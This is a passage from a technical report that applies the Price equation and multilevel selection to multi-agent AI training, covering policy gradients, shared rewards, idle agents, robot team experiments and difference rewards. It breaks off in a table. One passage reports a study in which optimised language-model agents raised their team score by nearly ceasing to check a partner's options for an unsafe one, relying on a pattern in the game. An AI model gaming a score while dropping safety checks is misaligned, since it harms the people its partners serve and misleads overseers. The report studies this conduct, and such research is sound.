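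van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, demonstrates the problem with simulated data. The simulation had 27,500 parents with trait values from 0 to 1, and a parent's expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of its trait. The trait therefore had no linear effect at all. The usual regression form of the Price equation nevertheless gave a linear effect of 0.984, and the equation still balanced exactly. When van Veelen added a squared term to the regression, the estimates were 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared one, close to the true values of 0 and 1. That version of the equation balanced exactly too. There is one such equation for every regression that includes a constant and a linear term, so exact balance cannot be a reason to prefer any of them. Van Veelen's answer is to choose between them with ordinary statistical tests of which model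 fits the data.

Contextual analysis has the same weakness when agents have to coordinate. Suppose a trait helps its carriers more as the share of carriers in their group, Z, rises, so that carriers have a fitness of 2 + 5Z and everyone else has 2. If one group of ten has eight carriers and another has two, the regression gives b₁ = 2.5 for an agent's own trait, z, and b₂ = 2.5 for Z. If the second group has four carriers instead, the coefficients become 2.8 and 3.2, although the fitness rule hasn't changed. Van Veelen treats such changes as a sign of a badly chosen model. Here the regression leaves out the product of z and Z, and including it would keep the coefficients the same.

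Frank replies that such critics confuse an abstract result with a model of a particular case. The equation can yield the same conclusions as an ordinary model once that model's assumptions are added to it. Both this reply and Gardner's defence of the equation as a definition are consistent with van Veelen's arithmetic. All three accept that the usual equation gives the correct direction of selection in this case, but they disagree about whether its coefficients explain that direction.

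When a developer analyzes a past training run, van Veelen's objection matters more for the coefficients than for the covariances. A between-group term of 0.36 correctly measures how the groups' copies and traits covaried. But the developer can read b₂ = 5 as the benefit of having cooperative teammates, or use it to predict a run with different teams, only if the regression has the right form.

Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon (2017), in *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, propose to build evolutionary theory on the rates at which individuals are born and die, rather than on fitness. These rates depend on who else is present, so they change after every birth and death. Fitness can at best be calculated from them, and no single measure of it may predict the long-run outcome. Biologists rarely know the rates, but in training methods that copy agents, the developer has written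 the rule that turns results into births and deaths. The approach is therefore more practical in training than in nature.

### Causes that don't add up

The word "selection" also suggests causation, which covariance alone doesn't establish. Agents that have trained longer might both cooperate more and leave more copies, even if cooperating did nothing for their fitness. Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait, which requires only that the trait covaries with fitness, from selection *for* it, which requires that the trait causes fitness. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that a problem remains even if we only want to show selection *of* a trait, because the effects of selection and of imperfect copying don't always add up to the total change.

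The public-good example with faulty copying shows why. Errors affected one in ten copies of a cooperator, so the share of cooperators fell from 50% to 49.5% instead of rising to 55%. The errors therefore lowered the final share by 5.5 percentage points. With the errors but equal fitness for everyone, the share would have fallen to 45%, so selection added 4.5 points. These two effects sum to a loss of 1 point, but the actual loss was half a point. Selection increased the number of cooperators' copies, and so also the number of errors. Comparing each cause with its absence counts those extra errors twice.

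When an agent leaves no copies, nobody can observe how its copies would have differed from it. Price set this difference to zero. Okasha and Otsuka argue that a causal analysis needs the difference that would have occurred if the agent had been copied. The choice alters the estimated effect of selection, but not the total change or the estimated effect of copying errors. This matters for training methods that discard many agents in every round.

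Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, doubts that selection at one level can be independent of selection at another. A group consists only of its members, so its success can't change unless something about them changes. In the maze example, reducing the trait's advantage from 4 to 2 halves both the between-group and within-group terms, because both measure the same individual advantage. Bourrat finds that contextual analysis doesn't provide independent levels either, and proposes a different way of dividing the Price equation.

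Okasha had already answered a version of this argument by saying that a group's success must depend on something about its members, but not necessarily on how many offspring they leave. An animal's success, for instance, doesn't depend on how many cells it has. Bourrat replies that the two kinds of success can't diverge in the long run if groups have a maximum size, because a type of member can keep multiplying only by filling more groups. Bourrat grants that Okasha's answer would work if fitness were not a long-run quantity. The covariances in a training log usually cover a single round of copying, so Bourrat's reply has less force there, although the shared dependence on individual advantage remains.

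### What the records can settle

Biologists do not agree on how to interpret a between-group term. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) reviewed 94 studies of group selection models, 68 of which discussed whether group selection and kin selection are equivalent. Twelve accepted the equivalence without qualification, three rejected it, and the other 53 either accepted it only in some cases or accepted the mathematics but denied that the two approaches explain the same thing. These counts are a rough guide to opinion, because one person classified all the studies and the search covered only papers with "model" in the title or keywords. Martins and Nomura think that whether a between-group term represents selection on groups depends on the process that produced the data.

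Records of agents' traits, groups and copies are enough to calculate how far the average trait moved, whether groups with more of the trait left more copies, and whether agents with the trait left more copies than teammates without it, even if the process that produced the copies is unknown. Whether the trait helped or harmed teammates is a causal question. Contextual analysis can estimate the answer if the regression has the right form and nothing else explains the pattern, but changing an agent's teammates and observing the result is a more direct test.

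In *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, Thies and Watson (2021) trace the conflict between contextual analysis and the Price approach to different assumptions about what an individual's trait does. In contextual analysis, the trait has the same effect on its bearer in any group, while in the Price approach it determines how well its bearer does relative to the rest of its group. Even a perfect regression on fitness records can't show which assumption is correct, so Thies and Watson call for experiments.

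Two copying rules for the maze runners give every agent the same number of copies, even though only the second involves competition between teams. Under the first rule, the developer copies each agent according to its own result, which gives a fitness of 2 + 4z. Under the second, teams first compete for places, and a team wins an average of 2 + 4Z places per member. Its members then compete for those places, and each gets the team's average plus 4(z − Z), which is also 2 + 4z. Contextual analysis gives b₂ = 0 for both rules.

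Adding a bonus to one team's score, without changing any agent's own result, would distinguish the two rules. Every member of that team would leave more copies under the rule with team competition, but the bonus would have no effect under the individual rule. A developer who wrote the copying rule can read the code instead. The code won't show how the agents' learned behaviour affects their teammates' rewards, so finding that out still requires an intervention in the training run.

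## Does the equation apply to gradient training, where nothing reproduces?

Gradient training has no copying rule for a developer to read. The same agents stay in the population throughout, and an algorithm adjusts their networks slightly after each batch of episodes. If the agents are the individuals in the Price equation, each one leaves exactly one successor, its own updated version. Every agent then has the same fitness, so both selection terms are zero and the whole change in the average trait is in the transmission term.

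*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) derives an equation for the share of agents in such a population at each setting of the parameters that learning adjusts. Agents move between settings as they learn, but none appear or disappear, so the population's average setting changes at the average rate of its members. The derivation assumes an infinite number of agents that all use the same learning method, though the equation also described simulations of 1,000 agents well.

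This accounting is correct, but it doesn't show the level at which training selects. An agent that learns to help its team and one that learns to exploit it both contribute to the transmission term. To find out why agents change, we can divide that term again, as we divided the change inside groups in the two-level equation. Each agent takes the place of a group, and the actions it might choose take the place of the group's members. An action's frequency is its probability under the agent's policy.

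### The policy gradient as a covariance

Let π(a) be the probability that a policy chooses action a, and r(a) the average reward that follows. The policy's average reward is the sum of π(a)r(a) over all actions. A policy gradient changes each parameter θ of the network in the direction that raises this average. The slope of the average with respect to θ is

slope = E(rs), where s(a) is the derivative of log π(a) with respect to θ

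Statisticians call s the score. It gives the proportion by which a small increase in θ would raise an action's probability. As *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) shows, the average score is always zero. This is because the probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever some actions gain, others lose. Subtracting E(r)E(s) therefore changes nothing, and

slope = E(rs) − E(r)E(s) = Cov(r, s)

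The basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, estimates this covariance from the actions agents sample. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward does not change the covariance.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and otherwise defects, and let θ be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The score is z − p, where z is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. Since p is constant, the slope is Cov(r, z), which is Price's selection term with actions as the individuals and reward in place of fitness.

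In the ten-agent game, the covariance under individual reward is −0.7p(1 − p), or −0.175 when p is 0.5. If the reward is the team's average, the covariance is 0.2p(1 − p), or +0.05 at the same p.

The derivation fails if a parameter determines which outcomes are possible. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives the example of drawing a number at random between 0 and θ, with a reward equal to the number. The average reward is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the score formula gives −1/2. Most policies for choosing among discrete actions avoid this problem because they use a softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities that are never exactly zero.

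### Actions competing for probability

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations, has a standard model of this kind of competition. In the replicator equation, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average. Applied to the actions of one agent, it reads

rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The difference in brackets is the action's advantage. The equation describes pure selection, since an action can become more or less common but cannot turn into a different action.

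The learning algorithm Hedge follows the same rule in separate steps. It multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The Price equation applies exactly here, with exp(ηr) as an action's fitness.

Ordinary policy gradients differ slightly from the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that a gradient step through a softmax multiplies each action's advantage by its probability an extra time, so the probabilities of rare actions change very slowly. If an agent's probability of cooperating falls from 50% to 1%, the next change in that probability, for the same difference in reward, is about 25 times smaller under the replicator equation and about 640 times smaller under a gradient step on the log-odds. A run that has almost eliminated cooperation may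 therefore be slow to recover it, even after the developer changes the reward to favour it.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a coin-matching game. The learner won a round by choosing the same side as its opponent, who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner had a third action that always lost. With the policy gradient, the learner's shortfall compared with the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while with Hedge it stayed constant.

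With more than two actions, the replicator equation and the softmax policy gradient can even move an action's probability in opposite directions. Suppose an agent chooses one good action 80% of the time, a worthless one 19% of the time, and another equally good one 1% of the time. Both good actions become more common under the replicator equation, but the softmax policy gradient makes the rare one rarer because the common one gains so much faster. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the replicator equation is recovered by natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters.

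When several agents learn together, each has its own population of actions, and the reward for an action depends on what the other agents currently do. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived linked replicator equations for agents that favour actions they remember as rewarding, assuming that the agents act many times between updates. If the agents' memories fade, the equations gain a term that makes rare actions more common regardless of reward. Two such agents playing rock-paper-scissors can settle into cycles or behave chaotically. The Price equation can account for each step of such a run but cannot predict where the run will end.

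### Frank's law of learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison from actions to the parameters of a network. The derivation starts with a population of networks that have different values of a parameter θ. With fitness measured relative to the average, the Price equation for the average parameter is

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

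As before, the covariance is a variance multiplied by a slope. With many parameters, the variance becomes a matrix M that contains all their variances and covariances. The slope becomes a list f, with one slope for each parameter while the others are held constant. Frank writes the transmission term as b and adds random noise, ξ, with an average of zero:

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

Frank calls f the force, because it pushes the parameters towards better performance. The metric, M, determines how far the force moves them in each direction. The bias, b, covers everything that shifts the parameters directly.

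Frank next removes the population. As the networks become more alike, the slope across them approaches the gradient at a single point, which is what gradient training calculates. Their variances also shrink towards zero, so Frank replaces M with a matrix that the algorithm supplies. In plain gradient descent, M is the step size. In Newton's method, it depends on the curvature of the performance surface, so steps are longer where the surface is less curved. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step size for each parameter and adds momentum, a carry-over from earlier steps that belongs in b.

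Evolution strategies are closer to biology. They create many slightly different versions of a network, test each one, and move the network towards the versions that did best. In this case, M describes real variation among networks.

For groups of networks, Frank applies the equation twice, as Price did:

Δθ̄ = M₁f₁ + b₁ + E(M₂f₂ + b₂)

Here M₁ describes how the groups' average parameters vary, and f₁ is the slope of a group's average fitness against those averages. M₂ and f₂ are the same quantities within one group, and E(…) averages over groups. M₁f₁ is the between-group term, and E(M₂f₂) is the within-group term. Together, b₁ and b₂ are the transmission term.

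Frank also applies this version to single networks whose training has a fast inner loop and a slow outer one. The look-ahead optimiser, for example, takes several ordinary gradient steps and then moves a stored copy of the network partway towards the result. Frank treats the inner steps as change within a group and the outer step as selection and transmission between groups. These "groups" are stages of an algorithm and need not correspond to teams of agents.

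Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says it is not an empirical hypothesis. It shows that many algorithms share a structure, and a developer can use it to measure both levels of selection in a real population of networks. For a single network, the developer or the algorithm sets M, so writing the update in this form doesn't show whether training favours helping teammates.

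### One network playing both sides

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both players use the same network, which cooperates with probability p, and their actions are independent random draws.

| Player's action | Partner's action | Player's reward | Sum of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
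| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

If a player cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the player's average reward is 1 − x + 4y − xy. An evolution strategy changes the network for both players at once, so x and y both equal p and each player earns 1 + 3p − p² on average. The slope of this reward is 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the network learns to cooperate. If p starts at 0.5, for example, a version with p = 0.6 earns 2.44 per player and one with p = 0.4 earns 2.04.

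Suppose the developer uses a policy gradient that credits each action with the reward of the player who took it. This gradient compares a player's two actions while the partner's probability of cooperating stays fixed at p. The slope is −1 − p, which is always negative, so the same network learns to defect. When p is 0.5, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3.

Crediting each action with the sum of both rewards restores the slope of 3 − 2p. When p is 0.5, cooperating produces an average sum of 5.5 and defecting 3.5.

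| Training method | What varies | Slope | Slope at p = 0.5 | Each player's final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | The network, for both players | 3 − 2p | 2 | 3 |
| Policy gradient, own reward | One player's action | −1 − p | −1.5 | 1 |
| Policy gradient, summed rewards | One player's action | 3 − 2p | 2 | 3 |

The policy gradient with own rewards goes wrong because it treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, even though the partner is running the same network. Raising p makes the player cooperate more, which changes its reward at a rate of −1 − p. It also makes the partner cooperate more, which changes the player's reward at a rate of 4 − p. The total effect is 3 − 2p, but the policy gradient omits the 4 − p.

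Hamilton's rule describes the same difference. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 + p and raises its partner's by 4 − p. When an evolution strategy alters the network for both players, their policies change together and relatedness to the partner is 1. When the players sample their actions independently, their networks are still identical, but one player's choice carries no information about the other's, so relatedness between their actions is 0.

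The two-level Price equation also applies to the pairs of sampled actions. With p at 0.5 and reward in place of fitness, the between-pair term is 0.25, because pairs with more cooperation earn more. The within-pair term is −0.625, because in a mixed pair the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The total is −0.375, and dividing it by the variance of the actions, 0.25, gives the slope of −1.5. If both players receive the summed reward, the within-pair term disappears and the between-pair term doubles to 0.5, which gives the slope of 2.

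Whether training favours cooperation depends on which unit varies and whether the players share its variation. An evolution strategy that gave each player a separately altered copy of the network would also favour defection. A policy gradient that used each player's own reward would favour cooperation if both players drew their actions from the same random number, since they would always act alike and earn 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

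Language models trained in this way also learn to defect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-source models on three games, using a policy gradient that gave each player its own reward. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and its actions called A and B so that the models couldn't simply rely on what they had read about it. The other two were about dividing items, and one of these let the players exchange messages. Although the models began with cooperative tendencies, their average rewards in all three games fell to the level that greedy players earn. The one-round calculation doesn't cover repeated games, where a player can punish defection later, but the chance to punish wasn't enough to keep these models cooperating.

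Piche and colleagues also describe training on the sum of rewards, which encourages policies that maximise overall welfare, but they warn that other agents can exploit a player that cooperates unconditionally. Their preferred method, Advantage Alignment, weights the partner's advantage by how well the player itself has done in recent rounds. Training reinforces actions that help the partner if those rounds went well, and actions that hurt the partner if they went badly. The resulting models earned higher joint rewards in all three games and still resisted greedy opponents.

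### Large steps, momentum and noise

The link between reward and change holds only for small steps. In the shared-network example with own rewards and p = 0.5, the replicator equation predicts that a step of size η will change p by −0.375η. For η = 0.1, it predicts p = 0.4625, and Hedge gives 0.4626. For η = 2, it predicts an impossible p = −0.25, while Hedge gives 0.05.

Momentum can make a network move against the current covariance. Suppose an optimiser keeps 90% of its previous step and adds the current gradient. After a long period with a gradient of −1, each step is −10, towards defection. If a change in the reward then makes the gradient +1, the next step is −8, and the network keeps moving towards defection for six updates. In Frank's law, these six steps belong to the bias term, although earlier selection produced them.

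Sampling adds noise. When p is 0.5 in the shared-network example, REINFORCE with own rewards and no baseline changes the log-odds by an average of −0.375 times the step size. But in a quarter of single samples both players cooperate, and those samples push the network towards cooperation. The replicator form is noisier still. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains that estimating it from sampled actions requires a correction for how likely each action was. An action with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 100 when it occurs. The softmax policy gradient has an extra factor that slows changes to rare actions, and this factor cancels the correction.

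Research on language models has tested a Price-like prediction about entropy, a measure of how varied a model's responses are. For small natural-gradient steps, *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π, advantage)

This is the selection term with a response's log-probability as the trait, since entropy is minus the average log-probability. If the responses a model favours also earn the most reward, its responses become less varied, which leaves less variation for later selection. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) proves related results about whether entropy rises or falls if the learning rate is low enough.

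The prediction did poorly in practice. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the actual change in entropy during training. The suggested explanation is that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while the training runs used a different optimiser. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a one-step estimate implied that entropy would stay constant, but in experiments entropy depended on clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change a response's probability.

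These failures arise when we use reward to predict change. The Price equation still holds if we define an action's fitness as its new probability divided by its old one, because that ratio includes the effects of the optimiser, momentum and clipping. Frank calls this the descriptive use of the equation. A developer can use it to calculate exactly how a completed update changed the average trait in a given situation, but needs further evidence to attribute the change to reward.

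### Evolution, breeding and gradient descent

Researchers disagree about how far gradient training resembles evolution. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic argue in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* that evolutionary algorithms and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on randomly chosen batches of data, become equivalent in a limiting case. To see why this is plausible, suppose a network produces slightly mutated copies, every mutation is as likely as its exact opposite, and better copies are more likely to survive. Mutations that improve performance then survive more often than their opposites, so the average surviving change points along the gradient.

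Only the averages match. In SGD, an unusual batch can push many parameters in a coordinated direction, whereas random mutations need not be coordinated. That difference may matter, since Kucharavy and colleagues note that the noise from its batches helps SGD find solutions that generalise better. The simple model also assumes that a network's performance doesn't depend on what other networks do, which is untrue of agents in a team.

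Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the evolution of human abilities is a bad analogy for AI training. Gradient training keeps what the network has learned. The animals in a generation take billions of learning steps during their lives, but all that learning disappears when they die, and selection then slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation.

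The Price equation can represent both patterns. Learning that an animal does not pass on affects its fitness but not the trait its offspring inherit, while learning that a network keeps enters the transmission term. Frank uses a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan to explain how discarded learning can still guide evolution. Individuals inherit a string of 20 bits, and only one of about a million possible strings succeeds. If individuals can try random changes during their lives, those born close to the successful string are more likely to find it and so tend to leave more offspring, even though their offspring inherit only the string the parent was born with.

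Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding also applies to gradient training, since developers choose what to reward. But gradient training gives developers finer control than breeders have. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while a gradient shows how to adjust every parameter at once.

The Price equation is still usable despite these differences, but findings about cooperation in evolution carry over to gradient training only if the same unit varies in both. For example, selection among teams of cloned robots compares whole policies, so its results may not hold for a team that shares one network and learns from each member's own reward.

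## Does a shared reward select for policies that help the team?

Filling a team with clones stops teammates from competing with one another, and so does giving every member the same reward. If an agent's number of copies depends only on that shared reward, teammates always have the same fitness, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero. This term would be zero even if the agents spent the whole episode stealing from one another, so it is not evidence of good behaviour. The policies the method favours can be identified only from the between-group term, which is small in large random teams.

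### Sharing the reward in random teams

Suppose a developer draws teams of n agents at random from a large population in which a share p of the agents cooperate. They play the public-good game with cost c and benefit b, so an agent's individual reward is bZ − cz. The variance of the trait is p(1 − p), and in random teams the variance of the team averages is p(1 − p)/n. Under individual reward, the selection term is

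b Var(Z) − c Var(z) = p(1 − p)(b/n − c)

Under shared reward, every member receives the team's average, which is (b − c)Z. The selection term is then

(b − c) Var(Z) = p(1 − p)(b − c)/n

With b = 5, c = 1, n = 10 and p = 0.5, the results are −0.125 under individual reward and +0.1 under shared reward. If the number of copies each agent leaves is 2 plus its reward, average fitness is 4. One round of copying then lowers the share of cooperators from 50% to 46.9% under individual reward and raises it to 52.5% under shared reward.

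The between-group term is 0.1 under both individual and shared reward. The within-group term is −0.225 under individual reward, because defectors earn more than their cooperating teammates, and zero under shared reward.

A trait that earns its carrier 4 and has no effect on anyone else, like the maze skill discussed earlier, would give the same 0.1. So would a trait that earns its carrier 9 and lowers the other nine agents' combined earnings by 5. A shared reward selects for whatever raises the team's total, and helping teammates is only one way to do that.

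*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a case where a team's score rose while its members almost entirely stopped helping each other. In a text game for two agents, each agent chose among several options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only its partner could find out which one, and the partner had to pay to check. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions, to improve the team's score with the model Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of decisions in which an agent paid to check for its partner fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this game, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

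A reward is fully shared only if the agents share costs as well as gains. In the economist Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of teams, members divide what the team produces, but each bears the cost of its own effort. Effort that benefits the team overall can then leave the agent who makes it worse off. If the members divide the gains equally, an agent benefits from its own effort only when b/n is greater than c, the condition for cooperation under individual reward. A developer who rewards every agent with the team's score but subtracts a penalty for each agent's own computation may therefore bring back the dilemma.

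Some language models make this comparison without further training. Malenfant varied how much of the team's gain a model would receive for checking on its partner's behalf. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was slightly less than what it lost by checking, and always checked when its share was slightly more. Fable 5 understood the payoffs equally well but checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off.

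### Why idle agents persist

An idle agent in a successful team leaves as many copies as the teammates who did the work. Selection removes idle agents only because teams that contain them do slightly worse on average, and one agent makes less difference to the average of a larger team.

The next table uses the same game, with p = 0.5 for the two selection terms. The last column gives the share of idle agents at which selection under shared reward balances copying errors. The calculation assumes that one in a hundred copies of a cooperator is idle, that copies of idle agents are always idle, and that the developer forms new random teams every round.

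| Team size | Selection term, individual reward | Selection term, shared reward | Idle agents that remain under shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 10 | −0.125 | 0.1 | 14% |
| 100 | −0.238 | 0.01 | 75% |

Selection under shared reward favours cooperation in every row, but in teams of a hundred it is so weak that copying errors of 1% leave three quarters of the population idle.

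Chance variation in reward between teams makes the problem worse. In teams of ten, a cooperator's reward is on average 0.4 higher than a defector's, while the reward varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.63. In teams of a hundred, the difference is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so detecting the difference as reliably takes about ten times as many samples. Policy gradients have the same difficulty. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) shows mathematically that the variance of an agent's gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) describes a "reward dilemma": a team-wide reward secures cooperation but slows learning in large teams, while separate rewards are faster to learn from but can miss solutions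 that require cooperation.

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) described a "lazy agent" problem in teams that learn from a single joint reward. The paper's remedy was a network that learns to split the team's expected reward into a separate value for each agent.

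A shared reward can also favour idleness. Suppose a job needs only one agent, and each of an agent's nine teammates independently does it half the time. The agent's own effort then changes the result in only one episode out of 512 on average. If that effort uses time or computation the team needs, the shared reward will probably discourage it. Something similar can happen early in training, when a beginner's experiments mostly get in the way of a teammate that has already learned the task. Staying idle is then better for the team in the short run, even if the team would eventually do better with two competent members.

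### Cloned and mixed teams of robots

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested how the evolution of cooperation depends on who is in a team and on whether selection compares teams or individuals. They simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that pushed tokens to one side of an arena. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's genome, a string of bits, encoded the network's weights. Some populations consisted of cloned teams, in which all ten robots had the same genome, and others of mixed teams, whose members were no more genetically alike than robots from different teams.

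The researchers compared two copying rules within each kind of population. Under individual selection, a robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its own score, while under team selection, a team's chance of being chosen was proportional to its members' total score. In mixed teams, the algorithm then picked a parent at random from the chosen team, so teammates had the same expected number of copies, as they would under a shared reward.

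The robots faced three tasks:

- **Individual foraging.** The arena held six small tokens. One robot could move a small token alone, and it earned 1 point for doing so.
- **Cooperative foraging.** The arena held four large tokens, which took at least two robots to move. Each one earned 1 point for every member of the team, including those that hadn't helped.
- **Altruistic foraging.** The arena held six small and four large tokens, with the same payments. A robot that fetched a small token while two teammates brought in a large one earned 2 points, and the two teammates earned 1 each.

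Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations. Every team's score was its average over ten three-minute trials. The researchers ran each of the twelve combinations twenty times and then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times.

| Task | Cloned teams, either copying rule | Mixed teams, individual selection | Mixed teams, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | High scores | Highest scores, near the maximum | Lowest scores |
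| Cooperative foraging | Highest scores | Lower scores | Lower scores |
| Altruistic foraging | Highest scores, mainly from large tokens | Lower scores, with most small tokens collected but few large ones | Lower scores, with a preference for large tokens |

In individual foraging, mixed teams under individual selection had an advantage unrelated to cooperation, because each mixed team tried out ten genomes at once while a cloned team tried out one genome ten times. Waibel and colleagues removed this advantage by giving cloned teams one trial instead of ten and cutting the mixed populations from 1,000 robots to 100. Mixed teams under individual selection then did about as well as cloned teams. Mixed teams under team selection still did worst, because the number of copies a robot left depended on its team's performance, even when the robot was much better or worse than its teammates. The formulas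 above suggest how much this can weaken selection. For a skill that helps only its owner, selecting whole random teams of ten gives a selection term one tenth as large as selecting individuals.

In cooperative foraging, the best cloned teams scored up to 70% higher than mixed teams. Mixed teams' scores did not differ significantly between individual and team selection, because every token gave all ten robots the same points, leaving individual selection no differences between teammates to act on. A further experiment again equalised the number of genomes and trials, but gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token instead of 1 point to every robot. Mixed teams then did better under individual selection than under team selection, though still not as well as cloned teams. Cloned teams may have kept their advantage because a robot in a mixed team must coordinate with nine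 different partners, who change every generation, while a clone has only one kind of partner.

In altruistic foraging, the two copying rules gave mixed teams similar total scores but led to different behaviour. Individual selection favoured robots that fetched small tokens for themselves. Team selection preserved the preference for large tokens but did not make the teams more productive. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed this difference in behaviour.

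Waibel and colleagues then changed the rewards partway through a run. For the first 300 generations, mixed teams evolved under individual selection, and the robots that moved a large token received all the points for it. The teams came to prefer large tokens. The researchers then divided those points equally among all ten team members. This made cooperation collapse, because the points for small tokens still went to individual robots. By generation 500, the teams preferred small tokens and had lower scores. If the points for both kinds of token had been shared, the within-group term would have been zero.

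Cloned teams gave the same result under both copying rules in all three tasks. Clones can earn different scores because one may start closer to a token than another, but they all pass on the same genome. The trait doesn't vary within a team, so the within-group term is zero under either rule. The between-group term is also the same under both rules, because a team's chance of being selected is the sum of its members' chances.

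The between-group term could differ if a robot's chance of being copied were not proportional to its score. Suppose all ten robots in a cloned team score 5, while in another team five robots score 8 and five score 0. Proportional selection favours the first team, which has 50 points to the other's 40. But a rule that keeps only the five best of the twenty robots would keep only members of the second team. Waibel and colleagues checked for this effect by copying only the top 30% of the population and found no significant difference in any task.

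The researchers recommend cloned teams when it is unclear how much cooperation a task requires. They did not test tasks that benefit from specialists, so the advice may not apply to those. They also did not test teams whose members were similar but not identical.

### Judging a team by its weakest member

A developer who gives agents a shared reward must also decide how to calculate it. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group’s performance by its weakest member*, compared three methods in a simulation where groups of four agents gathered food and could give it to one another. Every agent in a group received the same score, which was the average, smallest or largest amount its members collected. Each group was made up of either four clones or four agents drawn at random, and the researchers ran each combination of scoring method and group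 type 40 times for 50,000 generations.

Clones gathered the most food when the score was the average or the smallest amount, with no significant difference between the two. The food was divided much more equally when the score was the smallest amount. When only the largest amount counted, one agent ended up with most of the food. The pattern was similar with Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. In that experiment, one policy that controlled all four agents replaced the clones, and four separate policies replaced the random groups.

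Schossau and colleagues describe the cloned groups as undergoing group-level selection and the random groups as subject to "inclusive fitness", a term from kin selection theory. Teammates share the reward in both kinds of group, so none gains an advantage over another in any single trial. In this report's terms, the groups differ in assortment, with relatedness of about 1/4 in random groups of four and 1 in cloned groups. For a trait with a simple additive effect, this makes the between-group term four times as large in cloned groups. The experiment does not show that rewarding a team by its weakest member's score produces more food than rewarding it by the average score, or how either compares with individual reward.

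In the public-good game, a weakest-member reward can even prevent cooperation from getting started. In a team of ten, the first cooperator lowers the minimum reward from 0 to −0.5, because the member with the lowest reward in a mixed team is always a cooperator. Each additional cooperator raises the minimum by 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the team's average, so the incentive to cooperate is then slightly stronger than under an average reward. In random teams of ten, cooperation therefore spreads only if more than about 7% of the population already cooperates. If the shared reward is the team's average, cooperation can spread from any starting share above zero.

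### Paying agents for their own effect on the team

Difference rewards address the weak signal directly. Each agent receives the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives two aims for this design. An agent should gain only when the team gains, and its reward should depend as little as possible on what the others do. The design meets the first aim because an agent can't influence G₋ᵢ, the team's result without that agent, so any action that raises its difference reward raises the team's result by the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this kind of reward the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

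In the public-good game, each cooperator adds b − c = 4 to the team's total, so its difference reward is 4, while a defector's is 0. The next table compares the three kinds of reward in random teams of ten. Half the population cooperates, and the number of copies each agent leaves is 2 plus its reward.

| Reward | Between-group term | Within-group term | Total | Share of cooperators after copying |
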